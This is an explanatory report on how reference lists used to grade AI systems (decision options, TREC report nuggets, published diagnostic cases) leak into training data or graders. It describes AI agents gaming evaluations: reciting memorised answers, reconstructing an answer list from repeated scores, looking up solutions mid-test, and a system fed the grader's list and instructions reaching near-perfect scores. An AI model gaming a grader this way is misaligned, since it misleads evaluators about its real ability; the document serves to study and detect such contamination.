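# Leakage of reference option sets into AI agent training and graders

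## What a reference option set is and how it can leak

A reference option set is a list, written in advance, of the options that a competent decision-maker should consider in a given case. An evaluator can use it to grade an AI agent, here meaning any AI system that makes a decision or advises on one. The agent names the options it considered, and a grader (a person or a second model) counts how many of the listed options the agent named. A high grade is supposed to show that the agent searched well for options.

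That inference fails if the agent had already learned the list. It may have seen the list in its training data or worked it out from repeated scores. Either way, it can recite, which means producing listed options from memory without deriving them from the facts of the case. Leakage is any route by which the list's content reaches the agent, or influences the grader, beyond the list's intended use at grading time. Most research on leakage concerns similar kinds of list (facts that a report should contain, diagnoses, grading criteria), so it's often unclear how far the results apply to options.

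### Why grade the options considered

The outcome of a decision arrives late and depends partly on luck. Still, the National Academies' *Advancing the Art and Science of Decision-Making* (2026), a guide for practitioners, calls it natural to judge decisions by their outcomes. It gives the example of a company that rates its hiring decisions by how the new employees perform, regardless of how carefully it chose them. *Decision Quality* (Spetzler, Winter and Meyer, 2016) lists six requirements for a good decision, intended for judging it before anyone acts on it. The first is an appropriate frame for the problem, and the second is creative alternatives.

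Psychologists had reached the same point. In *Research and Theory on Predecision Processes*, a report on six years of experiments and theory for the US Navy's research office, Gettys (1983) complained that decision theory usually starts from a problem whose possible actions someone has already specified. A choice can be optimal within the decision-maker's model of the problem and still be poor in reality, because the model leaves things out. In *Creating More and Better Alternatives for Decisions Using Objectives*, Siebert and Keeney (2015) studied people facing important personal decisions and found that they identified less than half of their alternatives. The ones they overlooked were, on average, as good as the ones they found.

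Work on AI now uses the same reasoning. *Decision-Centric Research* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) discusses agents that carry out scientific research, where a run can fail at any of a long series of choices. The final result alone doesn't show which choices were sound, and to assess one, an evaluator must first identify the alternatives to it. In *D2VBench* (2026), a test of language models on everyday value dilemmas, a judge model receives the agent's answer and a "reason library" for each available option, and gives one point for every listed reason that the answer covers. An answer that covers three of the listed reasons about consequences scores 3 on that dimension. The library lists reasons rather than options, but the judge still grades the answer against a reference list, which is the mechanism that matters here.

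For options, the count usually becomes a share:

coverage = listed options found ÷ options listed

An agent that names 6 of 12 listed options has a coverage of 0.5. It gets no credit for an unlisted option, meaning a sound option missing from the list. There are probably many of these. If people miss more than half of the alternatives in their own important decisions, the people who write the lists will miss some too, though a team with time and expertise should do better than one person making a decision.

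### A real list, drawn from Reddit

In *Automating Alternative Generation in Decision-Making*, Kostiuk, Seyfried and Reed (2025) built a dataset that comes close to a collection of reference option sets. They found no earlier dataset for generating alternatives. They drew theirs from r/Advice, a Reddit forum where people describe a problem and strangers suggest what to do.

Two annotators read each post and some of its comments: the 50 with the most upvotes, 25 random ones, and those the post's author had replied to. They discarded posts that asked for medical or legal advice, needed specialist knowledge, involved a moral dilemma or were too open-ended. For the remaining posts, they broke every proposed solution into "components", the smallest possible actions, then rewrote each one briefly and merged repeats. The result covers 106 posts and 3,828 comments. Posts have about 14 solutions on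 average, ranging from 4 to 44.

One post is titled "Should I drop out of high school?" Its list has nine entries, including getting an equivalency certificate, looking into early graduation, giving up advanced classes to free up time, dropping out, and not dropping out.

The annotators had instructions to ignore the quality of a suggestion and to remove only jokes, sarcasm and offensive proposals. So each list records what a crowd proposed, which isn't quite the same as what a competent decision-maker should have considered. Each list also depends on who compiles it. On 15 posts that both annotators processed, an average of 36% of the extracted components appeared in only one annotator's list. Kostiuk and colleagues call this reasonable agreement, which it may be for a first attempt, but it's a lot of disagreement for a list used as an answer key.

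The central metric, "crowd intersection", is the same as coverage. A program compares the components a model generates with those that annotators extracted from the crowd's replies, then divides the number of matches by the number of components on the crowd's list. Two components match only if they agree in meaning, the order of actions, any conditions attached and the people involved. In the paper's example, an office worker has accidentally eaten a colleague's cookie, and telling the colleague counts as a different component from telling both the colleague and HR. An annotator checked 300 of the program's results by hand and found that 92% were right.

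Two other metrics measure what coverage misses. Distinctiveness is the share of a model's components that remain after removing duplicates, so it is lower when a model pads its answer by repeating itself. Creativity is the number of components not on the crowd's list, divided by the length of that list, so it can exceed 1. It gives some credit for unlisted options, but bad ones get as much credit as good ones.

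Kostiuk and colleagues tested LLaMa 3, LLaMa 3.1 and Gemma 2, three small open-weight models from 2024 with 8 or 9 billion parameters each. Average crowd intersection ranged from 0.016 to 0.043, and average creativity from 1.12 to 1.57. For a typical post with 14 listed options, the highest averages correspond to less than one match and about 22 suggestions that weren't on the list. The two annotators rated most of a sample of 327 generated components as useful, with moderate agreement.

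The paper concludes that the models miss important components. That may be right, but the strict matching must account for part of the gap, and results from such small, old models are weak evidence about current systems. The low scores suggest that these three models were not reproducing memorised copies of the crowd's lists, at least not in a form the matching program could detect.

### Four routes

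A list can leak if its text or a paraphrase of it appears in the training data, if scores reveal what is on it, or if its contents are predictable. Looking the list up during the test is a different problem, and it can happen even when the test is newer than the model. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology calls such lookups "solution contamination" in a 2025 account of cheating by agents.

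The familiar kind of leak is of the list's text. Someone publishes a list, a crawler copies the page, and a developer trains on the copy. Kostiuk and colleagues put their extracted lists behind a form on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets, "to avoid dataset leak". The form grants access automatically. It will keep out a simple crawler, but anyone who fills it in can still post the lists elsewhere.

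**The same content in other words.** The form protects the annotators' summaries but not the Reddit replies they summarised. Anyone can download those replies through *ConvoKit* (2020), an open-source toolkit that comes with a large collection of conversation datasets. *The Pushshift Reddit Dataset* (Baumgartner, Zannettou and colleagues, 2020) describes another copy, in an archive of Reddit posts and comments that goes back to the site's beginning. A Hugging Face contributor called KaraKaraWitch has since packaged Reddit data from Pushshift and other archivists, and lists language modelling among the intended uses.

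A developer could have trained a model on these 106 threads without accessing the gated dataset, though none of this proves that a particular model was trained on them. Each reply is a semantic duplicate of the list entry made from it, meaning that it has the same content in different wording. A developer who searched the training data for the exact text of the list would find nothing and might declare the test clean, although training on reworded test items can also raise a score.

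**Scores can reveal the list.** Suppose an agent names a single option and receives a coverage of 0.1. That score shows that the option is on the list and that the list has ten entries. If the next option adds nothing, it isn't on the list. With enough attempts, the agent can reconstruct the whole list without ever seeing it. Real agents rarely probe this systematically, but reinforcement learning can have much the same effect because it makes a model more likely to give the kinds of answers that scored well before. A developer who tries twenty versions of an agent and keeps the one with the best coverage also passes on some information about the list, though more slowly.

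An agent can sometimes guess entries on the reference list without having seen it. Given only the title "Should I drop out of high school?", an agent can produce two of the nine listed options, dropping out and not dropping out, for a coverage of 0.22. Fact lists for written reports can be similarly predictable.

Whether guessing works depends heavily on the form of the answer. CAISI found that agents often tried to guess the secret strings that count as answers in Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, by combining words and clues from the prompt, but they never succeeded. An option is easier to guess than a string that must match exactly, because it is an ordinary idea in ordinary language and a grader who accepts paraphrases will accept many versions of it.

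A simple check for predictability is to withhold the facts of the case and see how well an agent still does. Zeng and colleagues ran a version of this check on their benchmark of research decisions, where the model picks from a short list of candidate answers. They trained one small model on the full description of each research project, and another on only the research question, the decision to be made and the candidates. The model without the description chose correctly in 27.8% of test cases. Random picking would give about 30%, based on the number of candidates for each type of decision, so the model could infer almost nothing about the correct answers without the description. An evaluator could run the same check on an open-ended list by showing the agent only the title of the case. Coverage well above zero would mean part of the list is guessable, and the evaluator could report that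 figure as the floor.

### Items, kinds of items, and search

An agent that has been exposed to lists, or to scores based on them, may come away with three rather different things.

It may have learned the items of one list. This helps with that case and close copies of it, and nowhere else.

An agent may have learned what kinds of items reference option sets contain. The survey *Benchmark Data Contamination of Large Language Models* (2024) points out that training data can include a test's metadata, its label distribution and material about its context, all of which can affect a score. For option sets, the equivalent would be a habit of the people who write them, who might nearly always include doing nothing, asking an expert and talking to the other person. An agent that has learned this habit will score well on sets it has never seen, as long as the same people write them.

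The experiment by Zeng and colleagues gives an idea of how strong this effect can be. They trained a small model, with 0.6 billion parameters, on cases from two fields of research. On cases from a field it had not trained on, it chose correctly 89.4% of the time, against 36.4% for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a general-purpose model with no training on the benchmark. The small model can't have memorised the test cases, because their text did not overlap with the training text. But a program had generated both the cases and the correct answers from explicit rules, and Zeng and colleagues say that the benchmark measures agreement with those rules. The small model probably learned the rules, but its score doesn't show whether they are good rules. In a check on an earlier version of the benchmark, an independent model that answered without seeing the official labels agreed with them in only 15 of 60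 cases.

Showing a model a few lists is much weaker exposure than training it on hundreds, and it had much less effect when Kostiuk and colleagues tried it. They showed each model five or ten sample posts with their lists before asking about a new post. Gemma 2's crowd intersection rose from 0.016 to 0.038 with five samples but only to 0.033 with ten, and LLaMa 3.1's score hardly changed.

The agent may instead have learned to search better, which is the intended result. People can learn to do this. In four of their five studies, Siebert and Keeney had participants use their own objectives as prompts for thinking up alternatives, and the participants produced more and better alternatives. An agent that adopted a similar routine would find more options, both on and off the reference list, for any case and no matter who wrote the list.

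Coverage on a single list can't show whether an agent memorised the items, learned the habits of the team that wrote them, or searched well for options. Testing the agent on a new list for the same case exposes memorisation, and testing it on a list by independent authors exposes learned habits. Even then, habits and search will remain somewhat hard to tell apart, because knowing that postponement is usually worth considering helps an agent both match authors' lists and decide well.

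### An invented case with sixteen options

Suppose a case has 16 sound options, and a leaked reference list contains 10 of them, leaving six unlisted.

Agent A has never seen the list of 10 reference options. It works through the facts of the case and finds 5 of the listed options and 3 that aren't on the list. Agent B recites 9 of the listed options and offers nothing else. The grader gives A a coverage score of 0.5 and B a score of 0.9.

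The evaluator then writes a new list of 8 options for the same case, randomly drawing 4 from the old list and 4 from the 6 options outside it. Both agents give the same answers as before.

| | Agent A (searches) | Agent B (recites) |
|---|---|---|
| Listed options found | 5 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Unlisted options found | 3 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| Coverage on the leaked list | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Expected matches among the 4 old options | 4 × 5/10 = 2 | 4 × 9/10 = 3.6 |
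| Expected matches among the 4 new options | 4 × 3/6 = 2 | 4 × 0/6 = 0 |
| Expected coverage on the fresh list | 4/8 = 0.5 | 3.6/8 = 0.45 |

The ranking of A and B reverses. A keeps its score because it found half of the options in each group, old and new. B loses half of its score because it found only options on the leaked list.

B named nine of the 16 sound options and A named eight, so a grader who somehow had all 16 would still score B higher, at 0.56 to 0.5. But because of the leak, the grade can't be used to judge the agent's ability. On the next case, with no list to recite, A will probably search about as well as it did here, while B's 0.9 gives no indication of what B would do.

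The reversal also depends on how much of the fresh list is new. B's expected coverage is 0.9 times the share of the fresh list taken from the old one, so it falls below A's only when more than four ninths of the entries are new. If the evaluator drew the 8 options at random from all 16, only three eighths would be new on average, and B would still have the higher expected coverage. If the people writing the fresh list think along the same lines as the first team, their list could easily have too few new entries to put A ahead.

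An evaluator would also need many cases to tell the two agents apart, because the expected gap of 0.05 is small compared with how much the scores vary by chance. On any one draw of the fresh list, B matches 3 or 4 of the 8 options, while A can match anywhere from 1 to 7.

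## A report-writing system given the grader's list of facts

Agent B, the reciter in the invented case, closely resembles a system in a published experiment. In *Insider Knowledge* (2026), Dietz, Li and colleagues gave a report-writing system the list that its grader would use and measured how much its scores rose. The list held facts instead of options, but the set-up is otherwise much the same. In both, people wrote the list, a language model compares the answer with it, and the main score is the share of items found.

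### The task and its lists

The material comes from TREC, the Text REtrieval Conference, where the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) sets shared tests for search systems, and research teams submit their results. One of its 2024 tests, NeuCLIR, included a pilot report-writing task. A system receives a request in English and writes an English report, with citations, from a collection of about ten million news articles in Chinese, Persian and Russian.

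In an example request from *Overview of the TREC 2024 NeuCLIR Track* (Lawrie, MacAvaney and colleagues, 2025), a Hollywood reporter is writing about *Avengers: Endgame* and *Avatar* and wants to know when each film held the box-office record and what anyone did to bring audiences back. The report can have at most 2,000 characters.

To grade the teams' reports, a NIST assessor wrote a sample report for each request and then a set of questions that a good report would need to answer. Each question and its accepted answers form a nugget, which is one fact that a good report should contain. After the teams submitted their reports, the assessors tidied the questions and read the relevant articles, including every article the reports cited, to find more accepted answers. The final lists averaged about 14 questions. The teams saw the requests but not the lists.

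Dietz and colleagues used 19 of these requests, each with roughly 10 to 20 nuggets. They chose the collection because people had written all of its nuggets without help from a language model, and they knew of no other public collection of this kind for which that was true.

Even these careful lists had gaps. While reading the reports, assessors marked any sentence stating a fact that should have been on the list but wasn't. Lawrie and colleagues found an average of 0.55 to 1.89 such facts per report, depending on the language, counting only facts that the cited articles supported. The higher average, for a single report, is about a seventh of the length of a list. These facts are equivalent to unlisted options, and a report gets no credit for them in the main score.

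### How the grader scores a report

The experiment's grader is Auto-ARGUE, an automated version of the ARGUE framework introduced in *On the Evaluation of Machine-Generated Reports* (2024). It runs on Llama 3.3, an open-weight language model with 70 billion parameters. The model checks whether each sentence of the report contains an accepted answer to any question on the list and whether the cited article supports the sentence.

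Suppose the list has 15 nuggets, and a report has 12 sentences with one citation each. The report covers 6 of the nuggets, and 9 of its citations support the sentences they are attached to.

| Score | Formula | Invented report |
|---|---|---|
| Nugget recall | nuggets covered ÷ nuggets on the list | 6/15 = 0.4 |
| Nugget density | nuggets covered ÷ sentences in the report | 6/12 = 0.5 |
| Citation support | supported citations ÷ all citations | 9/12 = 0.75 |

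Nugget recall is the same as coverage. Padding a report lowers its nugget density because every extra sentence adds to the denominator. A report can score 1 on citation support while missing everything the requester wanted to know, because that metric doesn't depend on the grader's list of facts.

A recall of 0.4 would have been respectable in 2024. When human assessors graded the teams' reports, the best recall was below 0.5.

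### How Crucible writes a report

The same group built the report-writing system, Crucible. It works from its own list of nuggets, and *Incorporating Q&A Nuggets into Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Dietz, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes how it makes and uses that list.

Crucible first retrieves articles that look relevant to the request. A language model summarises each article and writes questions and answers based on the summary. Many articles cover the same events, so the system merges questions that mean the same thing. It then ranks the resulting questions by estimated quality and by how often each one came up, and keeps the top 20.

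Next, Crucible cuts the retrieved articles into chunks of about 1,000 characters and has the language model search each chunk for a passage that answers one of the questions. The model condenses any passage it finds into one sentence that makes sense on its own and records a confidence level. For a short report, Crucible keeps the sentence with the highest confidence for each nugget, cites the source article, and joins the sentences. For longer reports, it keeps up to 5 or up to 20 sentences per nugget.

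Dietz and colleagues changed only the first part of Crucible, replacing the step that generates its nuggets with the grader's nuggets. The system still had to search the articles for passages, condense them and cite them, but it no longer had to determine what the report should be about.

### What the list was worth

Crucible's nugget recall rose by between 44% and 59% when it was given the grader's nuggets. These are relative gains, so the invented report in the table would go from 6 nuggets to about 9. Recall can't exceed 1, so for it to rise by 59%, it must have started at 0.63 or lower. Without the grader's nuggets, Crucible was therefore missing more than a third of what the assessors wanted.

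When Dietz and colleagues combined the list with knowledge of the grader's instructions, recall, density and citation support all reached 0.97 to 0.99. They don't consider these scores a real achievement. The scores also don't measure the effect of a leaked list by itself, because they depended on knowing the instructions too. The relevant figure for the list alone is the gain of 44% to 59%.

The list alone didn't bring recall close to 1 because Crucible could include a fact only if it found a passage for it in the articles it had retrieved, and a short report has little room. The system and the grader can also disagree about the same sentence, since language models, as Dietz and colleagues note, are inconsistent when they look for nuggets in a text.

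Knowing how a test works may help even without the list. Dietz and colleagues compared the ordinary version of Crucible with GINGER, another system that builds reports from nuggets, which was designed for a different TREC test. Crucible scored at least 16% higher on every measure, and up to 100% higher on some. The researchers attributed this to their knowledge of the grading framework. The comparison is loose because the two systems differ in design and GINGER ran on a different language model. But results in the system paper also support their explanation. Crucible had a recall of 0.584 and BulletPoints, a simpler system built for NeuCLIR, reached 0.508, while GINGER reached 0.230.

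### Whether the reports got better

A higher score after a leak can still be accurate. The person who wrote each request also wrote the list, so a report that answers every question on it gives that person much of what they asked for. But Crucible's recall with the grader's list, like agent B's grade, doesn't indicate how well the system would choose facts for a new request.

Dietz and colleagues tested whether people would notice an improvement by comparing two reports answering the same request, about lawsuits against Bayer over its weedkiller Roundup. The ordinary version of Crucible wrote one, and the version with both the list and knowledge of the grader's instructions wrote the other.

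The team couldn't agree on which report contained more relevant facts. Some liked the range of figures in the ordinary report, which covered pending cases, lost cases and the size of settlements. The other report was clearer about who was involved, and one member found its citations more trustworthy.

The split verdict on this one request is weak evidence. Even if the leaked version were better on four requests out of five, a request picked at random would have a one in five chance of being an exception. The researchers were comparing versions of their own system, and they describe the exercise as a matter of curiosity. The second report also had two advantages, so even a unanimous verdict wouldn't have shown what the list contributed. At most, the split is a hint that a near-perfect score doesn't guarantee an obviously better report.

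Answering this properly would require people to regrade reports from all 19 requests, with and without the list, which Dietz and colleagues didn't do. Their scores come from an automated grader that ran on the same language model as Crucible. They also report a bug that left the instructions out of one of Crucible's prompts, so the exact percentages are less reliable than the direction of the effect.

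The experiment simulated the extreme case of a leak, in which Crucible received all the nuggets, word for word, when it needed them. A model trained on data that included the list would probably recall only part of it, and might not apply that part to the request. The experiment therefore gives something like an upper bound on the benefit for this system on this collection. It doesn't show how quickly the benefit shrinks when the system has only half of the list, or only a vague version of it.

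### Predicting a list without seeing it

Crucible sometimes generated the grader's nuggets by itself. For the Roundup request, the assessor's list included the question of how much the court had ordered Bayer to pay Dewayne Johnson, and Crucible generated the same question.

Crucible can also answer a question on the assessor's list while answering a different one of its own. It asked how many Roundup cases Bayer had lost, and the sentence it wrote in reply gave the number, three, and mentioned that the complainants had alleged that Roundup contained a carcinogenic ingredient. That also answered the assessor's question about what the lawsuits alleged. Crucible's questions and the assessor's concern the same events, so a sentence written to answer one will often answer another.

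The measured overlap depends on how strictly one counts. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DoGMaTiQ*, generated nuggets automatically for another NeuCLIR request, about the Murchison meteorite, and paired each of the 10 human nuggets with the most similar machine-made one. Two of the pairs matched in meaning. In the other eight, the two nuggets were different questions on similar topics, such as the meteorite's composition and the age of its materials. A strict grader would give the machine-made list a coverage of 0.2, and a lenient one could give it a much higher score.

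The ordinary version of Crucible did not receive the NeuCLIR lists, but its developers worked closely with NeuCLIR's organisers, and several were organisers themselves. They also deliberately wrote Crucible's nuggets in the style of the grader's. The results on new requests are therefore a cleaner test.

In *HLTCOE Evaluation Team at TREC 2025*, Dietz, Li and colleagues report Crucible's results at RAGTIME, the successor to NeuCLIR, where the requests were new and the lists stayed hidden during development. Most versions covered 30% to 35% of the human nuggets, and the median for all submissions was 33%. On NeuCLIR, Crucible had beaten one of the best systems of 2024. Familiarity with the older test may explain some of the difference, though the competition may have been stronger in 2025.

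How Crucible chooses its 20 nuggets from a larger pool is particularly relevant to learned habits. One version kept the questions that came up in the most articles, and it covered 26.7% of the human nuggets. Another version covered 33.1%, using a classifier that the team had trained on the NeuCLIR development data to recognise questions resembling those that people had written. The classifier had never seen the new lists, but NIST assessors had written both those and the lists in the development data.

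This is a relative gain of 24%, roughly half the gain from the full list in the other experiment. The classifier may have learned what readers of reports generally want to know, which would be a real improvement, or it may have learned the particular preferences of NIST's assessors.

In *Crucible @ Rag4Reports*, Dietz and Yang had a language model write 20 questions for each request without reading any articles. Crucible then used the questions to find passages and write reports as usual, and these reports covered 44.7% of the human nuggets. Dietz and Yang also tried questions based on comparisons between other systems' reports. With those questions, Crucible's reports covered 42.5% of the nuggets when it condensed the passages it found and 47.0% when it copied them word for word.

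So the questions from memory worked about as well as the others. The 44.7% score measures the finished report, not how much of the list the model guessed, because passages often contain more than the question asked for. The copied passages probably scored higher for that reason. Still, a model given only the request predicted fairly well what the assessors would ask. This is a partial version of the check in the previous section that withholds the facts of the case, and the result is well above zero.

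DRAGUN, a different test at TREC 2025, measures prediction more directly. A system reads a news article and proposes questions that a reader should investigate before trusting it. Assessors compare these with a human-written list, giving one point for a very similar question and half a point for a similar one. The HLTCOE team's three attempts scored 0.364, 0.493 and 0.621, against a median of 0.574. Two of the three used different prompts for the same task, so prompt wording can evidently make a large difference to how well a model predicts a list.

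RAGTIME's organisers also plan to measure prediction. *Overview of the TREC 2025 RAGTIME Track* (2026) announces a task for 2026 in which systems submit a list of questions that a report should answer, and assessors count how many nuggets the questions match. The organisers consider this skill useful because a system that can't identify the main points of a topic will struggle to write about it. Dietz and colleagues treat prediction as a threat to the test. Both views are reasonable. A system that predicts the list by working through the request and the articles has done what the test is meant to measure, but if it succeeds because it shares the habits of whoever wrote the list, its score is weak evidence of its judgement.

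### Why lists drafted by language models are easier to predict

The second possibility is more worrying when a language model helped write the list. Writing nuggets by hand is slow, so some evaluators have a model draft them. In some pipelines nobody checks the drafts, while in others, such as AutoNuggetizer, people review and filter them.

Dietz and colleagues argue that filtering doesn't solve the problem, because the surviving nuggets still come from the model. Suppose a model drafts 30 candidates and an assessor keeps the best 15. A system that uses the same model and happens to produce the same 30 candidates has all 15 nuggets, even without knowing which ones the assessor kept. If the assessor had written the 15 from scratch, some would probably be missing from the 30.

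Real systems won't reproduce a draft exactly, and a different model's output will differ from it more. *Insider Knowledge* used only human-written lists and didn't measure the effect, but Li and colleagues later found inflated scores when the system and the grader's list came from the same model. For options, the remedy is for people to write their own list before they look at the model's suggestions, which takes a lot of work.

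### From facts to options

The main result should carry over to options, and a leak could well have a larger effect there. Crucible had to find a passage for every fact and lost points whenever it failed, but an agent with a leaked list of 12 options can name them all and get a coverage of 1, regardless of the details of the case. If it would have found half of them unaided, the leak doubles its coverage.

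An evaluator might try to restore the missing step by asking the agent to justify each option with facts from the case. This would catch an agent that recites options that plainly don't fit, but it may not do much against a list written for that case, since every option on it fits. Crucible had to support its facts with real passages, and its recall still rose by about half. A system given the facts it is supposed to find can work backwards to the evidence, and an agent could do the same with a leaked option. The list also lets the agent skip the harder part, which is deciding which options deserve attention.

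NeuCLIR limits the length of reports, and Dietz and colleagues also measured density, so a system can't easily raise all its scores by including everything it can think of. Plain coverage doesn't penalize extra material, so an agent that has learned the usual kinds of options could name fifty of them and cover much of a list it has never seen. A cap on the number of options would make this guessing less effective, but it wouldn't hinder an agent that knows the exact list.

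It's less clear whether lists of options are easier or harder to predict than lists of facts. Two people who read the same articles about Roundup will come across the same court cases, which makes their lists of facts more alike. Advisers listing options have no shared set of articles to draw on, and may see quite different solutions to the same problem. On the other hand, some options, like waiting or asking for help, suit almost any case, which makes them easier to predict. Test scores don't settle the question. They were far lower on the Reddit lists than on DRAGUN's questions, but the Reddit test used much smaller models and gave no half points for similar answers. An evaluator would have to measure predictability separately for each set of lists, using the same matching rules as the real test.

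## Diagnostic cases published together with their answers

Doctors routinely write differential diagnoses, which are lists of conditions that could explain a patient's findings. An expert's list for a particular case works as a reference option set when an evaluator compares a model's answer with it. The entries are explanations rather than actions, and one of them usually turns out to be right, which is less common with options in a decision.

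### A century of case conferences

The best-known differential diagnoses by experts come from Massachusetts General Hospital. At its clinicopathological conferences, an expert physician receives a patient's history and first test results, reasons through the possible diagnoses and commits to one. The *New England Journal of Medicine* has published these conferences since 1923. Each article gives the case, then the expert's differential, then the confirmed diagnosis.

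The conferences have been used to test computers for almost as long as the idea of computer diagnosis has existed. *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024) traces the practice to a 1959 article in *Science*, which proposed complex cases as the standard for diagnostic programs. Early statistical systems, rule-based systems and symptom checkers were all tested on the conferences, as language models were later. The largest collection is CPC-Bench, which Buckley, Conci and colleagues built from 7,102 conferences in *Teaching large language models to reason like expert diagnosticians* (2025). Its differential diagnosis task uses 377 cases from 2015 to early 2025.

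### Scoring a differential

The usual score depends only on the final diagnosis. In *Towards Accurate Differential Diagnosis with Large Language Models* (McDuff, Schaekermann and colleagues, 2023), a Google study that *Nature* published in 2025, a model listed ten diagnoses for each of 302 conference cases. According to the preprint, the list included the correct diagnosis in 59.1% of cases (top-10 accuracy), and the correct diagnosis came first in 29.2% (top-1 accuracy). CPC-Bench also records whether the final diagnosis appears among ten candidates, and at what rank.

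Brodeur and colleagues used the Bond score, which runs from 0 to 5, and counted a list of diagnoses as correct if it contained the exact diagnosis (5) or something very close (4).

None of these scores gives credit for the expert's other candidates. A model that has memorised one published diagnosis and fills the other nine places with nonsense still gets full marks for top-10 accuracy. The text it has to memorise is also short. In the 14,489 diagnostic cases behind *TRAP* (2026), a study of memorisation, the median final diagnosis is 6 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), and the median case is 276 tokens.

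Other measures cover the rest of the differential diagnosis. McDuff and colleagues asked specialists to write their own differentials after reading the full article, then rate how complete the model's list was. The specialists gave 55% of the lists the top rating. A separate CPC-Bench task requires a model to match the expert's candidate diagnoses and the evidence for and against each.

Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) report the measure closest to coverage in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*. They extracted the diagnoses that the conference clinicians had considered in 61 cases and counted how many each model named. The typical model named at least three of these diagnoses in 65.8% of its attempts.

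### How the answers reach a model

The journal prints each case and its answer in the same article, so training on that article gives a model both. The journal has a paywall, but other websites may reproduce its cases, and researchers who use the cases generally accept that some models have probably been trained on some of them. An agent with search tools could also find the answer during the test. Buckley and colleagues gave their diagnostic system, CaBot, a database of medical abstracts and had to exclude entries for the conference cases.

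McDuff and colleagues at Google could search their model's pretraining data directly. They looked for 512-character stretches that also appeared in a case article and found at least one for 51 of the 302 cases. All 51 cases dated from before 2022. A search for such long stretches would miss a short summary that names the patient's condition.

Researchers without access to the training data have to test the model instead. *EarlyDx* (2026), a diagnostic benchmark built on hospital records, includes a test in which the model continues a radiology report from the first half of its findings. A program compares the continuation with the real second half and with a randomly chosen report. Two proprietary models reproduced a few ten-token sequences from the real report and none from the random one. The longest match was twelve tokens, which could easily be a stock phrase. *EarlyDx* concludes that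 the matches do not establish memorisation, but that exposure cannot be ruled out. A model could also remember a six-token diagnosis without being able to reproduce any of the surrounding report.

The test in *TRAP* checks for recall of the diagnosis itself by deleting the case and leaving only an identifier, so a correct answer has to come from memory. An evaluator could do the same with a conference case by giving only its number. A wrong answer would be weak evidence against memorization, because the full case might trigger recall where the number doesn't.

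### Comparing older and newer cases

The more common check is to test a model on cases published after its training cutoff, the date at which its training data ends. The model can't have trained on those cases, so if its scores on older cases depend on memory, it should score lower on the newer ones.

*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues at Microsoft, 2025) turned 304 conference cases into an interactive test. The model starts with two or three sentences about the patient, then asks questions and orders tests. A second model holds the case file and releases only what the first one requests. The researchers hid the 56 most recent cases, from 2024 and 2025, from the development team until it had settled on its methods, which kept the team from tuning the system to those cases.

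The systems did about as well on the 56 newer, hidden cases as on the 248 older ones, or better, and Nori and colleagues conclude that memorisation doesn't drive their results. One caption describes the newer cases as "provably outside the training corpora", which is too strong, since elsewhere they say only that most of the 56 came after the models' cutoffs. It's also unclear whether the two groups were equally difficult, since the study's 21 physicians, who averaged 19.9%, attempted only the newer cases. If the newer cases were easier, that could have hidden a drop in accuracy on cases the models hadn't memorised.

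Buckley and colleagues also report similar performance on newer cases. Brodeur and colleagues found that o1-preview, a 2024 OpenAI model, scored 79.8% on cases from before its training cutoff but 73.5% on later ones. The difference wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.59), but the percentages imply only 34 newer cases against 109 older ones. With so few cases, the true change could plausibly be anywhere from a 23-point drop to a 10-point gain.

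More cases would help, but the journal publishes fewer than 40 suitable ones a year. Measuring a score of around 75% to within five percentage points takes about 290 cases, or roughly eight years of conferences. Held-out cases also stop being new to models with later cutoffs. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 has a reported cutoff of May 2025, so most of Microsoft's hidden cases are no longer new to it.

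### Separating memory from difficulty

A model may score lower on newer cases only because they are harder. One way to check is to give the same cases to people who haven't read them. McDuff and colleagues had 20 physicians attempt the cases without help and reported their scores alongside the model's. The newer cases in this table date from 2022 onward, and the search found no overlap between them and the training data.

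| Correct diagnosis | All cases | Newer cases | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the model's top ten | 59.1% | 55.4% | −3.7 |
| In the physicians' top ten | 33.6% | 34.6% | +1.0 |
| First on the model's list | 29.2% | 35.4% | +6.2 |
| First on the physicians' list | 15.9% | 13.8% | −2.1 |

The model's top-ten score was lower on the newer cases and the physicians' was not, which may mean that the model remembered some of the older cases. The first-place scores suggest the opposite. Chance could move the model's top-ten score on the newer cases by about 12 points in either direction, so neither pattern is strong evidence. The preprint gives the size of the newer set as 65 cases in one place and 56 in another, and its percentages are consistent with 65.

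Another model can serve as the control instead. Lopez and colleagues used cases published between January 2024 and January 2026 and ran each one 20 times per model. Across the 17 model variants with cases on both sides of their cutoff, scores averaged 0.83 points higher on the newer cases. The researchers write that no variant did significantly better on older cases, but in their table two variants of Claude Sonnet 4.5 did, by 8.8 and 7.7 points.

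Google's Gemini 3 models and Sonnet 4.5 have the same reported cutoff, January 2025, so for all of them 31 cases are older than the cutoff and 30 are newer. Lopez and colleagues also gave every model a misleading clinician's list, from which they had removed the correct diagnosis.

| Correct diagnosis on the model's list | Older cases | Newer cases |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5, case only | 74.8% | 66.0% |
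| Gemini 3 Pro (low reasoning), case only | 75.5% | 82.7% |
| Sonnet 4.5, with misleading list | 75.8% | 58.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro (low reasoning), with misleading list | 77.7% | 79.0% |

Gemini did better on the newer cases, so they probably weren't harder in general. That makes memory a more likely reason for Sonnet's drop, although Sonnet may be weaker on the conditions in those 30 cases. The misleading list didn't lower Sonnet's score on the older cases but lowered it by 7.5 points on the newer ones, as one would expect if Sonnet remembered some of the older answers. But Gemini's scores moved in the same direction, by less, so the misleading lists for the newer cases may have been more persuasive.

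GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 have training cutoffs before all 61 cases, so they can't have learned the answers from the published articles. If their scores were also lower on cases published after January 2025, the likely cause would be a difference in the cases themselves. But Lopez and colleagues report only overall scores for these two models.

Comparing published cases with unpublished ones has the same problem, because the two sets can differ in difficulty. The study also used six unpublished patient vignettes. GPT-4o listed the correct diagnosis every time for five of them and 90% of the time for the sixth, compared with 56.6% for the conference cases. Both sets were new to the model, so the gap of more than 30 points reflects difficulty. If the unpublished cases had been harder, an evaluator might have mistaken the gap for evidence that the model was reciting published answers.

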